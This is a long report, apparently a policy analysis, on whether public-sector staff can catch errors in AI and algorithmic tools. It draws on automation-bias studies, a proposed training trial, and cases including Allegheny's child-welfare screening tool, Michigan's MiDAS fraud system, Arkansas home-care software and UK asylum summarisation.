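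The cadets behaved more sensibly, but paying attention to the description couldn't have made them more accurate. The researchers had randomised the quality of the advice separately from the description, so the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Agency staff who take test results seriously will likewise be misled if the results come from a vendor's brochure or from tests on another agency's claimants.

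Advice to check the tool's sources can backfire in a similar way. In the study of 46 doctors, participants judged whether the sources the language model cited supported its answer, which is roughly what a course on AI would have told them to do. When at least one source did, the share of doctors who switched to a correct answer rose from 34% to 77%, but the share who resisted an incorrect answer fell from 92% to 35%. The citations may not have caused the whole change, because wrong answers with a supporting source may well have been more plausible already.

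### Practice on known errors

The most promising kind of training may be practice on old outputs that trainers already know to be right or wrong, because it would show officials which errors they tend to miss. Officials seldom get this feedback at work. An officer who acts on a false flag may learn about it only if the claimant appeals, and by then a colleague is probably dealing with the case.

There is little direct evidence that training makes people better at judging outputs. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then did a diagnostic exercise with an AI chatbot. Because the students got both, the pilot doesn't isolate the value of practice. In the first aircraft experiment, people who got every practice plane right later changed their answers after AI advice 18%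 of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got none right. But everyone had practised, and the first group may simply have been better at recognising planes.

Practice could also make staff trust a tool too little. Dratsch and colleagues won the radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions in a row, and a trainer who shows ten errors in a row could presumably destroy it just as fast. The exercise should therefore include good outputs in roughly their usual proportion. Trainers should also update it whenever the tool changes, or staff will learn to spot the old version's mistakes instead of the current ones.

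### Confidence and productivity

Governments do evaluate AI training, but often by asking people how they feel or by timing their work. Neither reveals whether staff catch errors.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) shows that feeling knowledgeable about AI can be only loosely related to any particular skill. Participants learned about AI by role-playing the training of a language model. Afterwards, they scored 55.2 on a literacy questionnaire that asked them to rate their own abilities, compared with 51.4 for a control group. The trained group rated themselves higher at understanding AI and even at programming it, but the two groups hardly differed in how well they thought they could recognise AI's attempts to persuade them. Some of the higher ratings must reflect real learning, but self-ratings can't show how much of the increase was knowledge and how much was confidence.

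Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* summarises an evaluation of the Australian government's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, which ran from January to June 2024. Of participants who had received three or more forms of training, 75% were confident in using Copilot, 28 percentage points more than among those who had received one. This is a large difference, but staff who choose more training are probably keener on Copilot. Confidence in using Copilot also does not mean that someone would notice an invented figure in a summary. The evaluation found that 61% of survey respondents thought Copilot improved the quality of their work, but this is also self-reported. If training raises confidence faster than skill, staff may check Copilot's outputs less than they did before.

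The evidence from Brazil is about speed. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes a course for public servants in the Federal District, which contains Brasília. Like the Pakistani doctors' course, it lasted 20 hours, including four on limitations, risks and ethics. After Gomes introduced his method at the health department's internal control office, average processing time fell by 18.2%. At a similar unit in the economic development department, it fell by 50% and the production of technical reports rose by 85%.

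Gomes discloses that he devised the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the report that supplied the health department's figures. He compares each unit with its own past, so other changes could explain part of the gain. For instance, the health office's baseline year included an emergency in which staff worked on their days off to clear a batch of cases about to expire.

The health office reported no AI-related problems during the period, but staff who had accepted an invented precedent without noticing would have had nothing to report. The second unit took the sensible precaution of requiring a three-step human review of every AI-assisted draft before it went out. A count of the errors found at each step would be better evidence of the training's effect than the processing times are. Training may well have made these offices more productive, but work would also have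 sped up if staff had stopped checking.

### What a decisive trial would look like

A benefits agency could test the main kinds of training against one another with its own staff and its own tool:

1. The agency collects closed cases in which investigators have established the right answer, and runs the tool on them. It keeps the tool's real errors, so nobody has to invent any.
2. It assigns officers at random to one of four courses of equal length: general AI literacy, the error rates and known failures of this tool, practice with feedback on its past outputs, or a refresher on benefit law with no AI in it.
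3. Each officer then judges 100 new cases at the usual pace. The tool is wrong in ten of them, but officers don't know how many errors there are or where. They also judge a few cases without the tool, to show how well they do unaided.
4. The agency records whether the officer accepted each output, how confident they were and how long they took. It breaks the results down by group of claimant, to look for selective adherence.
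5. It repeats the test six months later and adds a type of error that none of the courses covered.

The refresher on benefit law serves as a comparison, because any day away from the queue might make people more careful. If the AI courses don't improve judgment more than the refresher does, the agency would do better to teach benefit law.

Such a trial would need a fairly large agency. Suppose that officers who took the refresher caught 35% of the tool's errors, and the agency wanted an 80% chance of detecting a course that raised this to 45%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the standard formula is

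wrong outputs needed per course = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

which gives 7.84 × 0.475 ÷ 0.01, or 373 after rounding up. But ten judgements by one officer provide less information than ten by different officers, because a careful person will tend to catch several errors and a careless one few. If the correlation between judgements by the same officer is 0.1, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, to 709. At ten wrong outputs each, that means 71 officers per course and 284 in all. Distinguishing between two courses that differ by only five points would take roughly four times as many. In the Pakistani trial, the 22 doctors who received flawed advice faced 66 flawed recommendations between them.

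The agency should decide what would count as success before anyone sees which course did better. A rise from 35% to 45% means catching only one more error in 100 cases, and overruling one more good output would cancel out that gain if the two mistakes mattered equally. How to weigh the two mistakes against each other is a policy decision.

Trials may also need to measure how serious mistakes are, as well as count them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists using AI, automation bias, strictly defined, occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse, although there were too few cases to be sure. A trial of home care assessments should therefore record how many hours of care a person would lose through each mistake, and have staff work at their usual pace.

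The test would still leave out cases the tool never flags. Kahn and colleagues note that their experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the tool gave no alert. A benefits agency could add some missed frauds to the 100 cases and see whether any course makes officers more likely to find them, although officers wouldn't see those cases in their ordinary work.

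## What happened when frontline staff used tools they did not fully understand

Laboratory studies of automation bias usually give people an unfamiliar tool for about an hour. At work, staff may use the same tool for years, talk to the people it scores, and answer to a manager who counts how often they overrule it. They could know very little about the tool and still catch many of its mistakes because they know so much about the case. How many they catch depends largely on whether they learned about the case from somewhere other than the tool.

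### The Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a model to help screen calls to its child-protection hotline since August 2016. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records on the people named in a report, including earlier reports, criminal history and mental health treatment. It estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). State law requires the county to investigate some kinds of report whatever the score, so the tool matters only for reports the county is free to dismiss.

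The call screener sees a score from 1 to 20 and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor then decides. A score of 18 or more normally makes an investigation "mandatory", but the supervisor can override this. On its undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still presents the tool as in use and says that it supports professional judgment rather than replacing it.

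### Miscalculated scores

Soon after the launch, a fault caused some database queries to return zero instead of a family's history. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether staff followed the bad scores, which nobody could ethically have tested by experimenting on real children. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what staff had seen and done up to December 2017.

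| Reports | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All reports marked "mandatory" | 66% |
| Reports marked "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |

The first two rows show that staff saw similar numbers for both groups of families but investigated the underestimated ones about twice as often. They seem to have had good reason. When social workers visited families in this band, they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated ones and 15% of the others.

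Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They were somewhat less likely to investigate when the "mandatory" label was wrong, but they still investigated 57% of those families. Some of these investigations were presumably justified anyway. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no equally clear sign that staff corrected overestimates.

The screeners could avoid the tool's errors without knowing when it was malfunctioning, because they had heard the caller and could open the county records that the faulty queries had failed to read. A screener who never looked at the score would have avoided its errors too, but staff did not ignore it entirely. Among the reports that the working tool would have marked as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards.

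Staff corrected many individual scores, apparently without identifying the fault behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. But they also think staff might have trusted that display and stopped reading the original records.

The fault was also unusually easy for staff to compensate for, because the missing information was a few clicks away. If the model had instead underestimated the danger to a kind of family that social workers also tend to misjudge, reading the records again would not have helped.

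Many of these screeners had learned to assess reports before the tool existed, which is another reason for caution. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without a tool. The senior workers may have been overruling good scores, so closer agreement isn't necessarily worse. But an agency that relies on staff to catch errors should worry about what happens once everyone who worked without the tool has retired.

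### Guessing how the score works

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed nine Allegheny call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Workers remembered some basic instruction in how to run the tool, but most knew very little about how it worked, even after years of using it. The county published documentation for the public but deliberately told its own staff little, because it feared they would manipulate the data they entered to get the score they wanted.

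They tried to work out the rest for themselves. Screeners bet on what a score would be before they ran it. Some calculated a score with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's record mattered. Many of their conclusions were right, such as that repeated reports about a family tend to raise its score. Others were wrong:

- Workers thought that more people in a report meant a higher score. This is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but additional children lower it.
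- Workers thought that a family's welfare records counted, although the county had removed them from the model in November 2018.
- One screener told the researchers that the current allegations had no effect, then reran a case with new allegations and watched the score go up.

Staff often made up for their limited understanding of the tool with their knowledge of the case. One screener knew that a child's father was in jail and had no contact with the child. The score seemed to be high mainly because the tool had counted the father, so staff overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. The tool had no record of the visit, so staff chose to investigate.

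The example of the jailed father also shows why knowing the facts of a case isn't always enough. The screener had to know that he was in jail and also suspect that his record was inflating the score. An official needs to know whether a score already includes a fact before combining the two.

Suppose a score implies a 10% chance of removal, or odds of 1 to 9, and the model has already doubled the odds because the caller alleged drug abuse. A screener who thinks the model ignores allegations might reasonably double the odds again, to 2 to 9, or about 18%, and so count the same allegation twice. The numbers are invented, but the misunderstanding is realistic, because the Allegheny model has considered broad categories of allegation since 2018 and several of the workers doubted that these mattered much to the score.

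Telling staff so little may not have prevented manipulation. One participant described holding back when entering allegations that might unfairly raise the score. This single account suggests that staff who don't know how a tool works can still try to game it, but will be guessing when they do. Holding back would also leave the county without an accurate record of the allegations.

### Permission to disagree

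Kawakami and colleagues report that some screeners and supervisors sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgment because their overrides were monitored. Supervisors had to write an explanation whenever they overrode a mandatory investigation, and an analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Staff didn't know whether there was an acceptable number, but some believed they had exceeded it in certain months.

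The written explanations were partly meant to tell the county about bad scores. Some workers said they rarely heard back, or were told why the score was right after all, and some had given up. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change in the inputs, which is the kind of problem that the people maintaining a model should want to hear about.

Managers may fairly often misunderstand why frontline workers object to AI tools. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed 16 people at three US agencies, most of them leaders or developers. Those who promoted AI tools described trying to "convince" frontline workers of the tools' value, and the reasons they gave for workers' objections often differed from the workers' own reasons. A manager who attributes an objection to a general dislike of AI is unlikely to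 check whether the tool's score was wrong.

The Allegheny interviews can't show how often staff deferred to the tool, or whether they were right when they disagreed with it. The researchers observed only 7 screening recommendations and 14 supervisors' decisions. They did find that staff can have good reason to disagree with a score even when it isn't wrong, because the tool predicts what will happen over two years, while screeners mostly want to know whether the child is safe now. For example, a teenager who skips school may get a high score because of family history without being in immediate danger.

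### Race and discretion

Discretion can introduce prejudice as well as remove errors, so it matters how staff use it. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions that Allegheny staff made with those that would have followed automatically from the scores. The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*", reran everything. These are the corrected shares of children whose cases were, or would have been, investigated:

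| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool's scores alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was much smaller with staff involved than it would have been if the county had simply followed the scores. This is partly because following the scores would have meant more investigations of both groups, but the relative difference was smaller too. Black children were 16% more likely than white children to be investigated when staff decided, and would have been 36% more likely under the scores alone.

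GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of the research for general readers, describes a worker who saw no reason to count a prison term from ten years ago against a family today. If old criminal records are more common among reported Black families, ignoring them will narrow the racial gap in decisions even if the worker never thinks about race.

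The result is weaker evidence for human oversight than it first appears. The last row of the table is hypothetical, because the county had no policy of letting the tool decide alone. The gap barely changed from what it was before staff had the tool. Staff usefully kept the tool from widening disparities, but the county could also have avoided that by not buying it.

The comparison also does not show that staff made better decisions than the scores alone would have. The original analysis found that the scores alone would have been 51.0% accurate, compared with 46.5% for staff using the tool. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the scores alone and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no clear conclusion about which was more accurate. Accuracy is also hard to measure here because the test is whether a child was later removed from home, which is partly a consequence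 of the decision to investigate.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which giving child-protection workers access to a risk score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of children with low scores. The paper suggests that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. This is compatible with the Allegheny results, because workers may correct some of a tool's errors while the tool corrects some of theirs. A comparison of human decisions with automated ones would not detect the tool's corrections of workers' errors.

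### Three hours of training in Colorado

Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, received more instruction, with three hours of compulsory training on a similar tool. It also scores children from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports soon after the tool was introduced. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score, and those teams opened it only after discussing the case and reaching an initial view.

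The transcripts contain just two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse, saw a score of 16 and took another look at some unexplained cuts. More often, caseworkers who disagreed with the score explained why it must be wrong, saying that it relied too much on the past or didn't account for help the family was already getting. Eiermann and colleagues never saw caseworkers question a score that matched their own view.

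Some of these explanations were good. The Colorado tool, unlike later versions of Allegheny's, did not use the allegations in the current report, and the training covered this. A team that had just read about a child's injury therefore knew something important that the score left out. But the caseworkers also assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, though this model didn't use them. Some admitted they hadn't read the training materials.

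The most basic misunderstanding was about the scale. One team, unsure what to do about a complicated report, looked up the score, which was 8. They took this as inconclusive because 8 is near the middle of a scale that runs to 20. But children with scores below 9 had a less than 5% chance of removal within two years, and even a score of 20 meant a chance of only 35%. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the score.

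The team could not have worked out what an 8 meant from what they knew about the family, however much they knew. They needed one fact about the tool, which was already in front of them. A low chance of removal doesn't prove that a child is safe, so the team might still have chosen to investigate, but they would have made that choice with accurate information.

Lack of understanding may not be the main reason the scores had so little influence. The teams had reached a view before they saw the score, and people don't like to change their minds in front of colleagues. Opening the score last is a sensible protection against automation bias, but it also makes a correct score easier to ignore. The researchers couldn't check whether the teams' decisions were correct, and the caseworkers knew a camera was recording them.

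### Checks that depend on the tool

The Allegheny screeners could check a score against a phone call that was not part of the model's data. A police operator comparing face search results with the original image, by contrast, has little to go on except the faces themselves. The software searches millions of photographs for the faces most similar to the suspect's, so even a wrong match may look very like the suspect. Someone who is good at reading case files won't necessarily be good at telling two such faces apart.

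The investigating officer is better placed to catch a false match, because an alibi or a phone record doesn't depend on how alike two faces are. The Detroit officers who arrested Porcha Woodruff could have noticed that she was heavily pregnant and the suspect wasn't, even without understanding the facial recognition software. Understanding it might have given them a reason to check.

Generated summaries pose a more serious problem because officials can end up reading them instead of the records needed to check them. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested language models on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help track a family's progress towards the goals in its plan, but they failed to detect developments that took social work training to recognise, which is where practitioners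 would have wanted help. An experienced social worker could notice what the models missed by reading the notes, but might never read them if the agency had introduced the model so that staff would not have to.

### Asylum interviews in summary

The UK Home Office has adopted two tools of this kind for asylum casework. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises applicants' interviews, and the department intended it to go live in January 2026. Asylum Policy Search, in use since at least November 2025, finds and summarises information about the countries applicants have fled. Officials use the interviews and country information to decide whether someone has a well-founded fear of persecution, and a wrong refusal can send a person back to be tortured.

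The Home Office's own evaluation of the pilot found that 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a 2026 legal opinion commissioned by the digital rights group Open Rights Group. If errors were equally likely in each summary, an official who read 20 would have about an 85% chance of seeing at least one inaccurate summary. The opinion found no measured error rate for the search tool, only that 5% of users were not confident in its accuracy.

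The 9% figure has limited use without some idea of what the errors were. They could range from misstating the month of an arrest to leaving out the torture that followed. According to the opinion, the public doesn't know how the Home Office measured accuracy, or whether the tool invented facts or merely summarised badly. The overall rate gives an official reason to be careful, but doesn't show which parts of a summary to check. An official who knew that the tool tended to omit events from the end of long interviews, for instance, could read those parts in full.

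According to the opinion, officials had no way to cross-reference a summary to the passages it was based on. They could still read the whole interview, and someone who did so carefully would need very little knowledge of the tool. But that would take up much of the time the summary was supposed to save. An official who reads only the summary knows only what the tool selected about the case, so they can't tell what it left out. Somebody who had conducted the interview might remember, but memory is unreliable after dozens of similar interviews.

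The applicant is the person most likely to notice a mistake. Open Rights Group's lawyers understand that applicants aren't told the department is using AI on their claims and don't see the output. Showing applicants the summary and asking them to correct it would be a fairly easy check, although they might need a translation and a lawyer.

The opinion argues that the tools may expose the Home Office to several legal challenges:

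- Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and inhuman treatment. A process that risks overlooking material facts may not be rigorous enough to satisfy it.
- Public bodies must make reasonable enquiries before they act, which lawyers call the *Tameside* duty. The Home Office could breach it by failing to assess the tools' accuracy, their risk of bias and their effect on the quality of decisions.
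- A decision can be unlawful because the reasoning behind it was defective. Relying on a summary instead of fully examining the interview could make it so.

These are arguments by lawyers for a campaign group, not findings by a court. They rest on public information, and the Home Office may have done tests or given instructions that it hasn't published. The lawyers say only that they saw no clear guidance telling officials to consider all the original material. Publishing such guidance, if it exists, would answer part of the criticism but make it harder to explain how the tool saves time.

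The strongest part of the opinion is about checking rather than knowledge of AI. Even if the Home Office gave every caseworker an excellent course on how language models invent and omit things, they would still have no quick way to find out whether a given summary contained either kind of error. Links from each sentence to the relevant part of the interview would help them catch inventions. Omissions are harder to catch because the missing material has no sentence in the summary to link from.

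### Staff who choose their own tools

In all these cases, an agency had chosen the tool and could in principle test it. Many officials now use chatbots that their employers haven't formally adopted. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. In the EU sample, 65% had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. In the UK, 55% had used it, up from 22% in the team's 2023 survey.

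Only 8% of the UK respondents knew of the government's Generative AI Framework, which had come out more than a year earlier. In every profession except technology, more than half of respondents knew none of the national and international guidelines listed in the survey. Frontline staff were at least as likely as their colleagues to use generative AI but less likely to know the guidelines, which is worrying because they deal directly with the public.

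The survey took place in March 2025, so use and awareness may have changed considerably since then. The respondents came from an online panel and the results are unweighted, so the percentages don't describe the whole public workforce. The awareness figures look particularly unreliable, because 9% of US respondents said they had heard of the British framework, a slightly higher share than in Britain. Some people probably ticked the names that sounded familiar.

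Staff can also follow rules without knowing the title of the document they come from. A housing officer whose manager has told them never to paste a tenant's details into ChatGPT already knows the most important rule. But 65% of the UK respondents said there wasn't enough guidance, so staff don't seem to be learning the rules in other ways either.

Most of this use is for office work. More than 70% of generative AI users wrote emails with it and over half used it to read, review or edit documents, while work directly with the public was the least common use in every profession. An official can usually check an email by reading it, since they know what they meant to write. Document summaries raise the same difficulty as the asylum tool, but there may be no pilot, no error rate and nobody at the agency who knows that a tool was used. Esnaashari and colleagues suggest sending guidance through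 supervisors, who knew the guidelines better than their staff, and attaching it to the tools people actually use, which the agency would first have to identify.

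## Can an agency check a supplied tool without its own experts?

In most of the cases below, staff who knew nothing about the software could have spotted serious faults because they knew what a correct output looked like. The agencies got into trouble when those staff didn't see the outputs in time or couldn't act on them. Finding out why a tool was wrong usually took someone with technical knowledge, but that person didn't have to be an employee.

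### Three tools for reviewing regulations

US agencies are supposed to review their old regulations from time to time, and some have tried software that looks for rules that are outdated or redundant, or that contain mistakes. For *Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023), Sharkey examined several of these tools and conducted 48 interviews, mostly with officials and contractors. The study was for the Administrative Conference, which then issued its advice on such tools, mentioned earlier.

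In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran RegExplorer, a tool developed by a contractor, the consulting firm Deloitte, on its regulations. It sent the flagged passages to the agencies responsible for them. Staff at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the big public health insurance programmes, found a "not insignificant number" of false positives. For example, the tool flagged a citation as broken when CMS had already replaced it elsewhere. The list was also long, so tracing each item back to its context took a lot of time. Specialists at the Food and Drug Administration thought the tool had done a "pretty good job" but also found errors. In 2020 the department issued a rule that corrected nearly 100 citations and some typing errors.

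These staff didn't need to know how RegExplorer worked, and they would have struggled to find out. When a member of the public asked about its algorithms, the department named some general methods and said the technology was proprietary.

But as with fraud flags, staff saw only what the tool had picked out, not what it had missed. The task was also unusually easy to check, since a citation either leads to the right place or doesn't. Sharkey points out that whether a rule is obsolete or too burdensome may have no objectively correct answer.

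The Defense Department built the prototype of GAMECHANGER in-house, then brought in the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, which was already supporting its data platform. The tool searches the department's enormous collection of internal policies and maps how they refer to one another. Staff use it to find who is responsible for what and to check whether a draft policy repeats or contradicts an existing one. A former official told Sharkey that a set of questions from Congress had taken four months to answer by hand, and that staff using the tool did the same analysis in four seconds. That comparison doesn't show how often the tool's answers are right.

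The department published GAMECHANGER's code, so another agency or a rival contractor can inspect it, but someone still has to do that work. When Sharkey looked, few outsiders had contributed and most updates came from one person. The department's policy experts can correct the map and add missing links by hand, but only if they notice that a link is missing. Officials who review regulations were keen to use the tool for that work too, but said it would be hard to find the resources to adopt it and train staff.

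The third project was a three-month pilot run by GSA, the central purchasing agency, with CMS. They hired two Dutch organisations, the research institute TNO and the software company BeInformed. BeInformed's staff translated a small set of regulations on subsidies for portable oxygen equipment into a form that a computer could analyse. CMS officials already knew that some of these rules were inconsistent about which devices qualified, and wanted to see whether the software would find the inconsistencies. It did, and CMS considered the pilot a success.

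CMS could set this test without any expertise in AI because its officials knew the answers. Unlike the checks on RegExplorer, the test could also have revealed problems that the tool missed. But a tool that finds a few known problems in one small area may still do badly on thousands of pages or raise many false alarms. The test was even easier if BeInformed's staff knew what they were supposed to find. BeInformed ran out of time to compare its results with those of simpler software. CMS staff received no training in the method, so they couldn't tell what it would cost to keep using it. GSA ended the pilot convinced that this was the right technology, but CMS wanted to evaluate the alternatives first, which seems the better response to one small test.

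Sharkey also interviewed officials at eight agencies outside these projects. None thought it realistic to build such a tool in-house, including those at an agency whose staff had significant programming experience. But one of the eight agencies was still able to judge a supplier's product. After a demonstration of Deloitte's software for analysing public comments, it declined to buy because the software helped staff understand the topics in the comments but didn't help enough with writing the final rule. Similarly, the Department of Transportation adapted free software for measuring the complexity of regulations but left out the machine learning component, which identified the industries a regulation affected, something the department already knew.

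### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraudulent claims and decide what to do about them. A Colorado-based company supplied the system, which cost around $50 million. MiDAS checked claims from the previous six years, so the agency could accuse people over claims from as early as 2007. The state seized paychecks and tax refunds from people it had wrongly accused, according to the Michigan Attorney General (2022).

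Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015. The best-known figure about the system, its 93% error rate, applies to findings that no person had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. This would explain why the state had confirmed only a little over 20,000 false accusations by early 2017, not the 46,500 expected if 93% of all 50,000 cases had been wrong. At a 93% error rate, 20,000 false findings would come from about 21,500 cases. The total rose as the state reviewed more cases, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts it at about 40,000 people.

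The agency could have discovered this without an engineer. If an experienced claims examiner had picked 20 of the unreviewed findings at random and decided each case afresh, a true error rate of 93% would have given a better than 99% chance of finding at least 15 of them wrong. An agency needs the 865 cases calculated earlier to measure a modest error rate precisely, but it can detect a very high one with far fewer.

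Nobody at the agency did this in time. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged failing to have a person check the system's conclusions, and making things worse by imposing large penalties automatically. Those were decisions about how to use MiDAS, and the state would have been responsible for them even if the supplier's code had been flawless.

Appeals, audits and lawsuits revealed the errors. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) describes a state audit that found only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. The error rate among all fraud findings may have been lower than 92%, because innocent people are presumably more likely to appeal, but the figure should have alarmed anyone who saw it. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified the people it accused, so they couldn't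 appeal in time. This was unfair to them, and it deprived the agency of warnings about its own system.

The agency then moved away from automated findings, and the state reassigned the agency's director. One lawsuit, by the United Auto Workers union and others, ended in early 2017 with an agreement to review the cases. Another, filed in 2015, led to a $20 million settlement that a judge approved in January 2024, more than ten years after the state began using MiDAS to accuse people.

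### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, the nurses who assessed disabled people in Arkansas for home care had wide discretion over how many hours each person received. State officials thought this invited favouritism and adopted an algorithm instead. InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers, had designed the algorithm, and a vendor, the Center for Information Management, turned it into software for the state. It used about 60 items from a nurse's assessment to sort people into categories, each with a set number of hours.

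*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes how Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved. The assessor who told her about the cut didn't seem to understand the reason for it either. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who later co-wrote *Rethinking the Loop*, heard the same thing from other clients and recalled nurses saying, "It's not me; it's the computer."

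De Liban sued the state in federal court, where he asked Brant Fries, InterRAI's president, to use the assessment of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, to work out her category by hand. Fries looked over her numbers. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had been using the wrong calculation and said the state would restore her hours.

The vendor had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes. Fries later reported that this had harmed about 19% of all the people in the programme. He denied that it was an "error" and called the choice between the two versions a "very, very marginal call", though his report described the version with diabetes as a "slightly better" match for Arkansas. Nobody defended the second fault. The vendor had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly gave them too few hours. (The amputee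 with "no foot problems" was a different kind of mistake, because an assessor had entered that description.)

Of the agency's staff, the nurses were best placed to notice a problem, because they met people whose hours had fallen sharply even though their needs hadn't changed since the year before. But the nurses couldn't tell a coding error from an intended cut, because the state had expected some people to lose hours under what it considered a more objective system. Somebody had to compare the software's results with the algorithm's written design to tell the two apart.

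That job needed a little technical skill. The algorithm fits on about 20 printed pages, which Lecher says are hard to decipher without expert help. Arkansas could have hired a specialist to recalculate a few cases by hand before it cut anyone's care. If the diabetes omission affected 19% of people, a random sample of 20 would have had about a 98.5% chance of including at least one affected person. The specialist would also have needed to deliberately include a few people with cerebral palsy, because a small random sample could easily have missed them.

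AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), which summarizes a workshop that included De Liban, says that the Arkansas faults emerged only after someone examined the code and its documentation during the lawsuit. It also says that agencies commonly contract with vendors that "handle everything", while frontline staff have little or no involvement in how the tool calculates its results. Technical experts at the workshop thought testing the outputs first could have reduced the harm sooner in some of these benefits cases.

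Appeals gave Arkansas no useful warning of the software's errors. Of 196 people who appealed at one point, only nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. An official who treated appeals as a test of the software would have concluded that it was right about 95% of the time. People can't easily argue that a program has miscoded their illness when they don't know how it is supposed to work. In internal emails, some officials nevertheless suggested that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to the missing hours. De Liban asked how those people were supposed to find a fault that the department had missed.

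In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the formula because the state hadn't given the public adequate notice. A federal official then told the state that it couldn't simply let nurses set hours at their discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Even if the official was right, an agency can ask nurses to report hours that look wrong and have someone else investigate.

### Tools built inside government

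Building its own algorithm would not necessarily have helped Arkansas. Idaho built one for a similar programme, and from about 2011 some people's funding fell by as much as 42%. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, even though no vendor owned it. A lawsuit revealed that officials had thrown away most of their data because it was so flawed, then built the formula from the rest. Eppink (2023), a lawyer who represented the families, told a US Senate committee that even the system's creators couldn't explain some of its unfair results. According to Eppink, officials hearing appeals would say that questioning the result was beyond their authority and expertise.

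Gules-Guctas studied 71 court dockets from disputes over algorithms in disability, unemployment and food benefits. The errors arose in translating legal requirements into code, because of flawed data, poor design choices or the limits of the system. Disputes that reach court aren't typical, but the finding explains why one kind of expert often isn't enough. A programmer may faithfully implement a misreading of the law that a benefits lawyer may not be able to spot in the code.

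A tool written at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in 2025 shows what can happen when a programmer works without subject experts. The VA runs about 170 hospitals and pays contractors for services ranging from research to internet access. President Trump had ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer working for DOGE, started on 17 March and wrote the first version of the tool the next day to help with this review. He had nearly 15 years of experience in software but none in health care or government. His program used a language model to read each contract and label it "MUNCHABLE" if the VA could do without it.

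In June 2025 the newsroom ProPublica published an investigation based on the tool's code and a list of more than 2,000 contracts it had flagged. The tool had valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, including some worth as little as $35,000. It extracted the values from the text of the contracts, although a public database already held the correct ones.

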